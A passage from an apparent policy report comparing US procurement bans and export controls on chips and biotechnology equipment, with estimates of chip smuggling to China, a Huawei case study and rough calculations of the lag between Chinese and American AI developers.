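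None of these proposals binds anyone until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a final text. The cybersecurity proposal would change the most for Huawei, because it would turn advice that many governments had not followed into a legal duty. The biotechnology proposal would regulate DNA sellers directly, whoever their customers are, whereas the American policy works through grantees.

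The Commission has started changing its own cloud purchases without waiting for a cloud law. In October 2025 it opened a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services and said it would score bidders on "sovereignty", including their exposure to foreign laws and dependence on foreign suppliers. An American company could still bid, but its home government's legal powers over it would lower its score.

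The UK has a more centralised system than the EU. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, ministers can put a supplier on a debarment list if they consider it a threat to national security. The supplier can appeal to a court. The Act also prohibits discrimination against bidders from countries that have a procurement treaty with the UK, so British buyers are freer to reject a Chinese company for commercial reasons than an American one.

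## What have export controls on chips and biotechnology equipment achieved?

US export controls have made the best AI chips scarce in China, but hundreds of thousands have reached Chinese companies anyway, mostly through smuggling. China's own output of AI chips is still tiny next to America's. The controls on biotechnology equipment are newer and much narrower, and nobody appears to have measured their effect.

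### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list that gives each restricted product a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090 (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). BIS considers some licence applications to sell listed products to restricted countries case by case. It applies a "presumption of denial" to others, which means it refuses nearly all of them.

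Other rules depend on the buyer or the use. If a Chinese company is on the Entity List, suppliers may need a licence to sell it even ordinary goods. Under end-use rules, a seller needs a licence if it knows the product will help with a specified activity, such as making advanced chips in China. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a letter. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), BIS used such a letter to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. The letter covered any foreign person anywhere in the world.

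The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. The chip may contain no American parts, but TSMC makes it with American machines and software. If the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list, TSMC needs a US licence to send it to China. TSMC has a strong reason to comply because it could not easily run its factories without American suppliers.

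BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP

That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

### Four years of changing rules

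In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of chips that both reached 4,800 in total processing performance (TPP) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its restricted chips but had slower connections. Chinese developers could still train large models on them, so in October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower, at about 2,400 TPP, but had fast memory that made it useful for running trained models.

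The 2022 rules also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping some Chinese factories. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

The Biden administration's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) recounts how the administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 but allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 the administration went much further and let companies apply to sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory.

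BIS tightened its controls again in November 2026. It had already restricted shipments of chips, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that tries to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (roughly 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is a small fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a model. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

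The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might send them on to China. Customers with American headquarters are exempt. BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its controls on model weights.

### What can companies sell to China?

In early December 2026, the legal position for the main chips was as follows.

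| Chip | Approximate TPP | Can a company sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Yes, with a licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Yes, with a licence that BIS considers case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | The same as the H200 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | No, in practice, because BIS presumes it will refuse |

The United States attaches conditions to sales of the H200 and MI325X chips to China. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). A company's sales to China may not exceed half its sales in the United States. The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan on their way to China.

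Congress may soon turn the Blackwell policy into law. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence act, one of which would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Sales have been far below what the rules allow. Documents in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026) show that companies applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list. But EconoTimes' *U.S.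 Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark these chips as "Approved, not shipped".

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. These figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. Several large Chinese internet companies had reportedly received about 10,000 each. By withholding approval for large-scale imports, the Chinese government was doing at least as much as the American one by late 2026 to keep H200s out of China.

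### What did the controls cost American suppliers?

The best-known estimate comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed staff report. The report compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls with similar companies whose customers had not. It calculates each supplier's abnormal return, the change in its share price beyond what the overall market's movement would predict.

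The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the market in the weeks around the announcement, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to stop selling to Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

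The study measures the cost of losing particular customers, and share prices also reflect investors' fears of what might follow, such as Chinese retaliation. It covers the period before the AI boom had much effect on sales. Nvidia has since grown so fast that the controls' effect is hard to see in its accounts. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up 103 per cent in a year. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China was about 2 per cent of that.

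Nvidia would almost certainly have sold more to China without the controls. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest a large market, although companies may have asked for more than they expected to get. But manufacturing capacity was scarce, and Nvidia could often use it to make chips for American customers instead, so losing a Chinese order did not necessarily reduce its total sales. Makers of chipmaking equipment had fewer alternatives, because China is one of their largest markets.

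The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2025 that losing the Chinese market completely would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year. It also expected them to cut research spending by about a quarter. Both projections assume a break with China far more severe than the present controls.

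### How many restricted chips reached China?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and news reports. The rest of the median is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so it depends heavily on judgement.

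Other methods also suggest smuggling on a large scale:

- In 2025 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.
- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.
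- Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each were an H100 using about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that would be more than a million chips.

Trade figures can wrongly suggest smuggling because China records imports by where they were made, while other countries record exports by where they were sent. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia can therefore appear in Malaysia's exports to China but not in China's imports from Malaysia. Many servers also contain no AI chips. Nanos and colleagues rely more on price. Servers going to China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers.

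On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of Nvidia servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the final customer. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in such cases had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, because the chips could not transmit their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check a chip's location.

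Smuggled chips are a large part of China's supply. Epoch AI said its median estimate of smuggled computing power was roughly a third of the Chinese total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.7 million by adding up legal shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and foreign cloud computing. A colleague's independent estimate, based on how much AI work Chinese companies do, was 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk admits that both could be wrong. Epoch AI's total may be lower partly because it did not count rented foreign computing.

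If the 879,000 chips BIS approved were all H200s and all arrived, they would add about 879,000 H100-equivalents, because the two chips calculate at the same speed. That is more than the median estimate for several years of smuggling, so the change in licensing policy could matter more than any realistic improvement in enforcement.

### Can China make its own AI chips?

China does not yet make enough AI chips, or good enough ones, to replace Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports strict controls, estimates that Chinese production, measured by computing power, was 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and would be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. The institute includes in American production the chips that American companies design and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The percentage can fall while Chinese output grows, because Nvidia's output is growing too.

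Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, does not plan to match Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027. In congressional testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He added that Huawei's newest chip in 2026, the Ascend 950PR, did not match Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Developers can connect more of the weaker chips to make up for their lower peak speed, but this uses more electricity and more of a limited chip supply.

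Much of China's difficulty in making advanced chips comes from its limited access to foreign equipment. The smallest features on a modern chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with very short wavelengths of light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it send one to China. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines that have to print each layer several times, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips.

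High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. Huawei relied on foreign memory that it had stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT has only recently begun to develop a substitute. Huawei also got around the controls on manufacturing. Through an intermediary, it had TSMC in Taiwan make the core silicon for some of its AI chips, reportedly more than two million pieces.

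Chinese factories still legally buy large amounts of foreign chipmaking equipment because the controls leave out most machines for older chips. A House committee found in October 2025 that they had spent $38 billion with the world's five largest makers of this equipment in 2024. These purchases could make China more self-sufficient in older chips, and engineers can adapt some of the machines to make more advanced ones.

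### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Epoch AI estimated in January that the gap had averaged about seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Benchmarks may understate the gap because companies can train for them, and American developers have stronger unreleased models.

Export controls cannot account for the whole gap. American companies already led in large language models before October 2022, and they have more money to spend on computing. Beijing has also limited imports of H200s. But Chinese developers have trained their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, which narrows the gap whatever chips they use.

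A simple calculation shows how much computing power alone might explain. Suppose the computing that goes into the most advanced models grows by a factor of g each year, and a Chinese developer has 1/k as much as its American rival. If nothing else mattered, its lag in years would be:

lag = log k ÷ log g

If g is 4 and the American developer has ten times as much computing power, the Chinese developer should be about 20 months behind. A seven-month lag would imply only about a 2.2-fold difference. The tenfold figure is an illustration, but the real difference between the largest developers is probably well above 2.2-fold, so Chinese companies must be making up some of the gap in other ways. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points to better software, models that need less computing power, and chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export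 rules.

There is better evidence that a shortage of chips has held Chinese developers back to some extent. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said their access to computing is limited. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness to their investors, although doing so could help them lobby for more chips. A developer with too few chips may also train a good model but struggle to serve many customers, a problem that benchmarks would not measure.

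### Buying time or speeding up self-reliance?

Supporters argue that even imperfect controls give the United States more time, which matters if AI is improving quickly. In April 2026, the chairs of two House committees said after a classified briefing that the controls had "strengthened America's advantage" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and CXMT, which they had avoided because foreign products were better. In the critics' view, Nvidia loses customers as a result, and China develops an industry that the United States cannot cut off.

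The two arguments lead to different predictions.

| | If controls mainly buy time | If controls mainly speed up self-reliance | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip output | Stays far below American output for years | Grows quickly as new factories open | 1 to 2 per cent of American output |
| Quality of Chinese chips | Falls further behind | Catches up | Still well behind, and the gap may be growing |
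| Response to an offer of American chips | China buys as many as it can | China prefers its own | Companies wanted them, but Beijing held them back |

The first two rows support the view that controls have bought time. The third gives critics some support, because a government that expected to depend on Nvidia indefinitely would have little reason to turn away H200s. China's rules on state-funded data centres also give critics some support. Beijing may also have turned away the H200s because it worried that Washington would cut off the supply again, as it had with the H20.

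China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan the next year. The controls may have sped up this effort, but they did not start it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If those dates hold, the controls will have delayed China by several years, but critics will be able to argue that they also helped create a permanent rival to ASML.

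Selling China more chips would not necessarily restore its dependence on the United States. The Institute for Progress estimated in March 2026 that the H200 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year. Chinese developers would benefit immediately, while Beijing could continue to protect Huawei by limiting how many H200s they bought.

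### Why allies matter

During the Cold War, the United States controlled technology exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in 1950. It grew to 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of products to keep from the Soviet bloc, and any member could block another's request for an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

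CoCom's export controls worked best when its members were the only good suppliers of a product and enforced the rules equally. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet navy's suppliers milling machines for submarine propellers, with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines harder to hear, although the submarines were already getting quieter. A single company's sale could undo years of restraint by companies in other member countries. In 1988, Congress punished Toshiba and Kongsberg, partly by barring them from government contracts for three years.

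CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and does not let members veto one another's sales, so the United States had to seek agreement on chip controls elsewhere. In 2022 the United States imposed controls largely alone. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own equipment controls in 2023. Their controls matter because Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML make machines that American companies cannot fully replace. In its 2025 investigation, the House committee found that differences between the three countries' rules still let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

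The foreign direct product rule lets the United States act without its allies' consent. But if it uses the rule too often, foreign companies have a reason to design their machines without American parts. The Match Act, another of the three bills that Chow (2026) discusses in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, aims to bring allied equipment controls into line with American ones. China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was, because it is one of the largest customers of the companies the allies would have to restrain.

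### Controls on biotechnology instruments

In January 2025 BIS began to require licences to sell high-parameter flow cytometers and specialised mass spectrometers to China and some other countries. The cytometers measure many features of individual cells as they pass through a laser, and the spectrometers analyse whole proteins. BIS said that the instruments can produce large amounts of high-quality data for training AI models in biology, and that China could use the results for military purposes, including biological weapons.

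This rule appears to have had no major public changes since. No public figures show how many sales it stopped or whether Chinese laboratories bought similar instruments elsewhere. The rule still does not cover most ordinary laboratory equipment, including the great majority of DNA sequencers.

Older controls deal more directly with biological weapons. Since 1985 the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries and the EU, has coordinated controls on dangerous pathogens and on equipment such as large fermenters. Its controls also cover machines that can make long stretches of DNA with few errors. In 2021 the United States added software for those machines to its own control list. China is not a member, but it controls many of the same products.

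Biological tools are harder to control than advanced chips because many more companies make them. Only ASML makes EUV machines, but companies in the United States, Japan and China make flow cytometers. In March 2025 China stopped Illumina, the leading American maker of gene sequencers, from selling its machines there. It could do this with little harm to itself because the Chinese company MGI makes an alternative.

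Biotechnology equipment is also easier to smuggle than chipmaking equipment because it is cheaper and smaller. An EUV machine costs well over $100 million and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it. A benchtop DNA synthesiser can cost less than $100,000 and fit in the back of a car, and laboratories sell used machines to one another. Scientists can also send biological data and design software abroad over the internet. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that denial works best for scarce hardware, which is a reason against broad controls on biology.

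Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, so export controls that stop two-thirds of them can still slow a company down, but someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need only one synthesiser. Controls on biotechnology instruments make more sense for slowing a large research programme that needs many of them. Even then, hospitals and universities use the same machines, so refusing a licence can delay ordinary medical research.

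## When is a procurement ban the better tool, and when an export control?

A procurement ban reduces a government's dependence on a supplier, whereas an export control denies a rival something it needs. The United States has used both against Huawei. Federal agencies may not buy Huawei's network equipment, and chipmakers need a licence to sell the company chips made with American technology.

Procurement bans and export controls have different purposes, so they should be judged differently. A ban succeeds if the agency stops using a supplier's products and can still do its work, even if the supplier sells more elsewhere. An export control succeeds only if the rival gets less of what it needs, or gets it later or at a higher cost.

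### The main differences

| | Procurement ban | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The government's own reliance on a supplier | A rival's access to an input |
| Legal reach | Agencies, and often contractors and grantees | All exporters, and foreign companies that use American technology |
| Who pays | Public buyers and contractors, through higher prices and replacement costs | Exporters, through lost sales |
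| Speed | Days if an agency decides alone; often one to five years if Congress legislates | Can take effect at once |
| Ways to evade it | Relabelled products, inaccurate supplier declarations | Smuggling, intermediaries, rented computing |
| Need for allies | Low | High, unless one country controls an essential step |
| Reversibility | Congress may have to act, but buyers can then return | Officials can lift it quickly, but customers may not return |
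| Likely retaliation | Bans on buying from American companies | Restrictions on materials that American companies need |

The biggest practical difference is that export controls depend more on allies. A federal office that removes a Huawei router gets most of the benefit whether or not Spain does the same. But if the United States stops selling a machine that Japan also makes, the customer can order the Japanese one. Formal agreements among exporting countries have become less useful for preventing this. Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security* reports that Russia, a member of one such agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has often vetoed new controls since 2022.

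The cost of a procurement ban is easier to see than the cost of an export control. Congress had to provide about $5 billion to replace small phone companies' Chinese equipment, so it knew roughly what that policy cost. When an export control stops Nvidia from making a sale to China, the loss doesn't appear in the federal budget, which may make officials too ready to use such controls.

Companies can evade both tools, but the penalties for breaking export controls can be much larger. Mariani notes that Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over unlicensed exports to China. A contractor that wrongly says it has no Huawei equipment mainly risks losing its contract. Export licensing also gives officials information that a purchasing ban does not, because applicants must describe what they want to sell, how much and for what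 purpose. After the US added Huawei to the Entity List, US officials could see for the first time what the company was buying from American industry, according to Oreglia, Lobo and Burroughs in *Fragmentation, Securitisation and Interdependencies in the Global Economy*.

Lifting an export control does not necessarily undo its effects, because the customer may have redesigned its products in the meantime. Oreglia and colleagues cite tests of a Huawei phone in May 2020, a year after the Entity List decision. The share of components made in the United States had fallen from 11 to 1 per cent, and the Chinese share had risen from 25 to 42 per cent. Once a procurement ban ends, a buyer can more easily go back to a cheap supplier.

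China's retaliation has also done more harm in trade disputes than in procurement disputes. Its purchasing ban of June 2026 mostly affected American arms makers that had no sales to Chinese agencies. In April 2025, it began to require licences for exports of seven categories of rare earths, metals that aerospace, defence and chip companies need. It extended the controls to five more categories in October, then suspended the extension for a year in November. Mariani says this pressure led the United States to pause a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. However, the April controls were a response to President Trump's tariffs, so American export controls were only one cause of the dispute.

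### Huawei under both tools

Huawei is the best test case because it faced both tools within two years. Congress passed the procurement ban, Section 889, in August 2018. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei could still buy much of the same technology through intermediaries or from foreign suppliers. The department closed most of that gap in May 2020 by extending the controls to chips made abroad with American technology.

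The table compares these dates with Huawei's results. Huawei's 2022 annual report gives its revenue for 2018 to 2022, and its next report adds 2023. Later revenue figures are from eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* and Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). The network figures are the research firm Dell'Oro Group's estimates of Huawei's share of worldwide telecom equipment revenue, as reported by Converge Digest, Fierce Network, TelecomLead's *Huawei strengthens lead in global telecom equipment market* and, for 2025, TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*. Phone sales up to 2020 are from Gartner (2020) and Gartner (2021). Later phone figures are from other research companies, so small changes between years mean little. Dashes mark missing data.

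| Year | Main US measures | Revenue (billion yuan) | Phones (million) | Network share | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Section 889 becomes law (August) | 721 | 203 | 28% | Normal |
| 2019 | Entity List (May); Part A starts (August) | 859 | 241 | 28% | American suppliers need licences; Huawei stockpiles |
| 2020 | Controls reach foreign-made chips (May); Part B starts (August) | 891 | 183 | 31% | Loses reliable supply of advanced chips |
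| 2021 | Wider investment ban (June) | 637 | 35 | – | Stockpiles and older chips |
| 2022 | FCC ban on new approvals (November) | 642 | – | – | Stockpiles and older chips |
| 2023 | New export licences stop (January) | 704 | 36 | 30% | Advanced phone chip made in China (August) |
| 2024 | Eight licences revoked (May); memory controls (December) | 862 | 49 | 31% | More Chinese-made chips |
| 2025 | Warning against using Huawei's AI chips | 881 | 47, in China only | 31%, first half | Chinese-made chips, stockpiled foreign memory |
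| 2026, first half | – | 468 | – | – | Newest AI chip still behind Nvidia's 2022 model |

Section 889 had no visible effect on Huawei's revenue, which grew by 19 per cent in 2019 and reached a record in 2020. The company had little American business to lose. The Americas accounted for less than 5 per cent of its revenue in 2021, though the share may have been larger before the ban.

The Entity List hurt Huawei's phone business because Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei phones, and customers outside China expected to have those apps. Huawei sold more phones in 2019 than in 2018, but sales fell by 24 per cent in 2020, which Gartner blamed on the loss of Google's apps. Some of the fall was probably due to the pandemic, since Samsung's sales also fell, by 15 per cent.

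The largest drop came after the 2020 chip rule. PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%* reports an estimate by the research company Omdia that Huawei's shipments fell by 82 per cent in 2021, while Samsung's rose by 6 per cent. Part of Huawei's drop came from its sale of the Honor brand in late 2020. Honor shipped 39.8 million phones in 2021, and adding them back still leaves a fall of about 61 per cent. The sale was a result of the controls, because as a separate company Honor could buy American technology again. The buyer was a group led by a company owned by the Shenzhen city government, so the sale gave the Chinese state more direct control of a large phone maker. Deng's *Huawei faced difficult days as global smartphone sales plunged, executive says* reports that Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, later said the company's annual phone shipments had dropped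 to about 20 million.

Huawei's network business also needed advanced chips but kept its lead throughout. Huawei reserved its stockpile for its core businesses, and the same number of chips lasts much longer in base stations than in phones, which it had been selling by the hundred million. Chinese telecom operators also kept buying its equipment, but Huawei had a substantial share outside China too. That share was about 18 per cent in 2022, according to JW Insights' *Chinese tech giant Huawei leads the global telecom equipment market in 2022*, and 21 per cent in the first half of 2025. Dell'Oro attributes this to Huawei spending more on research than its competitors and concentrating on countries where it is allowed to sell (Signal Integrity Journal, 2026). Ryan and Burman (2024), in *The United States–China 'tech war'*, similarly found that many countries chose Huawei's cheaper 5G equipment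 despite American pressure.

By 2025 Huawei's revenue was within about 1 per cent of its 2020 record, but the company depended much more on China. Chinese customers received about 95 per cent of the phones it shipped in 2024, according to Counterpoint Research's *Huawei says its AI phone has 'emotions' trained by DeepSeek* (2025), and China supplied 70 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to Quartr's *H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Replacing foreign technology is also expensive. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributes the fall in first-half profit mainly to research spending and more expensive components. Some of that research was for cars and AI, which Huawei might have pursued anyway.

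### Why Huawei cannot settle the question

The sequence suggests that the 2020 chip rule hurt Huawei far more than Section 889 did, but too much happened at once to measure either effect separately. Part B of Section 889 started three months after the chip rule, and between the two dates the UK ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The pandemic also disrupted sales that year.

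Section 889 names both ZTE and Huawei, but the 2020 chip rule was aimed at Huawei, so ZTE offers a rough comparison. ZTE's share of the network market rose from 8 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2024, which fits the view that a purchasing ban does little damage to a company with a large home market. However, ZTE adds only one more case, and its phone business was smaller than Huawei's.

Huawei also had advantages that a smaller company might not have. It had begun work on its own operating system in the mid-2010s, and companies backed by local governments bought the businesses it had to sell. Oreglia and colleagues argue that money let Huawei quickly replace standard parts, but not the best chips or the software for designing them. They also cite general research on sanctions, which finds that the damage is greatest in the first two or three years, before the target adapts. Huawei's revenue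 was lowest in 2021 and 2022, which fits that pattern.

### How the tools interact

American export controls and Chinese purchasing preferences together give Chinese chipmakers a more secure market than either would alone. Export controls remove a better competitor, but only while Washington keeps them in place. A state purchasing rule still protects Chinese chipmakers if Washington lifts the controls.

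A hypothetical Chinese chipmaker is deciding whether to build a production line that costs 10 billion yuan. The line will earn 14 billion if Nvidia's chips stay out of China but only 2 billion if they return. If the chipmaker considers the two outcomes equally likely, it expects to earn 8 billion and does not build the line. Then Beijing requires state-funded data centres to buy Chinese chips, which guarantees the chipmaker 10 billion even if Nvidia returns. Its expected earnings rise to 12 billion, so the line becomes worth building. This may help explain why Beijing held back imports of the H200 after the United States allowed them.

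A Chinese company that loses foreign suppliers can also buy more from other Chinese companies, even if the government doesn't order it to. Huawei bought more phone chips from Unisoc, a Chinese competitor of its own chip business. Unisoc's market share grew, and in 2021 it briefly overtook Samsung in phone processors.

An assured market does not give a chipmaker the machines it needs, and in late 2026 Chinese chipmakers seemed to be short of advanced equipment and memory, not customers. American controls on chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many Chinese factories can make. Restricting only chips would give China's industry customers without slowing its growth, but if Washington restricted only equipment, Chinese AI developers could train their models on Nvidia's chips. The case for using both is therefore stronger than for either alone,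 provided that the equipment controls remain effective.

Export controls on chipmaking equipment can also increase the need for procurement bans. Chinese factories can still buy most of the machines for making older chips, so some of their investment probably shifts to those chips. The resulting cheap chips may end up in products that American agencies buy, which Section 5949 is supposed to prevent.

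A procurement ban needs an affordable replacement for the banned product. Without one, the buyer pays more or keeps using the old product, as some rural phone companies did with their Huawei equipment.

### Keeping a foreign AI model out of government systems

The US government needs a procurement ban to keep a Chinese AI model out of its agencies. An export control governs what American companies sell abroad, so it does not stop foreign products from coming in.

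The ban will work if agencies have good alternatives and can find out which model a product contains. They already have alternatives, since American developers offer them large discounts. To catch relabelled models, contracts would have to make sellers disclose the original model and require the same of their suppliers. Neither a procurement ban nor an export control would stop an official from using a Chinese chatbot on a personal phone. Agencies need staff rules and network blocks for that.

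When a European government uses an American model, US export controls are part of the risk, as the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. A European agency could protect itself through procurement by choosing a model it can download and run on its own servers, but it would still depend on the developer for future versions.

Critics of a nationality-based ban can argue that the government should test models instead. An open Chinese model run on an American server sends no data to China, and researchers can inspect it more freely than a closed American one. For low-risk work, such as summarising public documents, a ban may deprive agencies of a cheap and useful product for little gain in security. The objection is weaker for intelligence and weapons systems, because a test could miss a deliberately planted flaw and using a different model costs little compared with the possible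 damage.

### Slowing a rival's AI training

Procurement bans can do little to slow Chinese AI developers because those developers earn almost nothing from American agencies. Export controls can slow their model training if it depends on scarce hardware, the other countries that make the hardware cooperate, and the controls also cover rented computing.

The earlier formula for a developer's lag gives a rough idea of the possible delay. If the computing behind the most advanced models grows fourfold each year, a developer that loses half its computing power falls back by six months. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. Losing all of them would set Chinese developers back by 3.5 months:

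log 1.5 ÷ log 4 = 0.29 years

In the other direction, the 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for China by May 2026 could add about 44 per cent to a Chinese total of 2 million H100-equivalents. By the same formula, this would put Chinese developers about three months further ahead than they would otherwise be. These calculations give only a rough idea of scale, because they assume that the leading developers gain or lose chips in proportion to the whole country and cannot make up the difference with better software.

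The two tools could work together in cloud computing. The Pentagon could refuse to buy from cloud companies that rent advanced chips to Chinese developers anywhere, even in amounts too small to need an export licence. A large cloud company would probably accept that condition to keep its defence business. But neither tool can withdraw a model that anyone can already download, or easily stop a Chinese developer from using an American model's answers to train its own.

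The main argument against the export controls is that they may give the United States a few months' lead while creating a permanent competitor. Gallagher and colleagues found that past attempts to deny military technology slowed determined countries but rarely stopped them, and encouraged them to develop their own. Cooperative agreements were often weaker but lasted longer. A short delay could be worth a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s if the next few years of AI development are unusually important, but probably is not if AI develops more gradually.

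### Reducing dependence on foreign drug manufacturing

Export controls are a poor way to reduce dependence on foreign drug factories. Ending US sales of laboratory equipment to Chinese manufacturers would not create new capacity elsewhere, and it could interrupt the supply of drugs that American patients take. A procurement ban gives drug companies a reason to change manufacturers, but it works only if federal money matters to them and other factories have spare capacity.

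Suppose drug companies use 100 units of factory time a year, 30 of them at manufacturers that the government plans to ban. The remaining factories provide 70 units and run at 90 per cent of capacity, so they have room for about eight more. Drug companies cannot replace the other 22 until someone builds new factories. In the meantime, prices rise and some drugs arrive late.

The government could avoid much of this by ordering from new factories before it bans the old ones. The BIOSECURE Act gives companies time to switch suppliers, but it does not guarantee orders for new factories. It also excludes particular companies, whereas the dependence is on a country.

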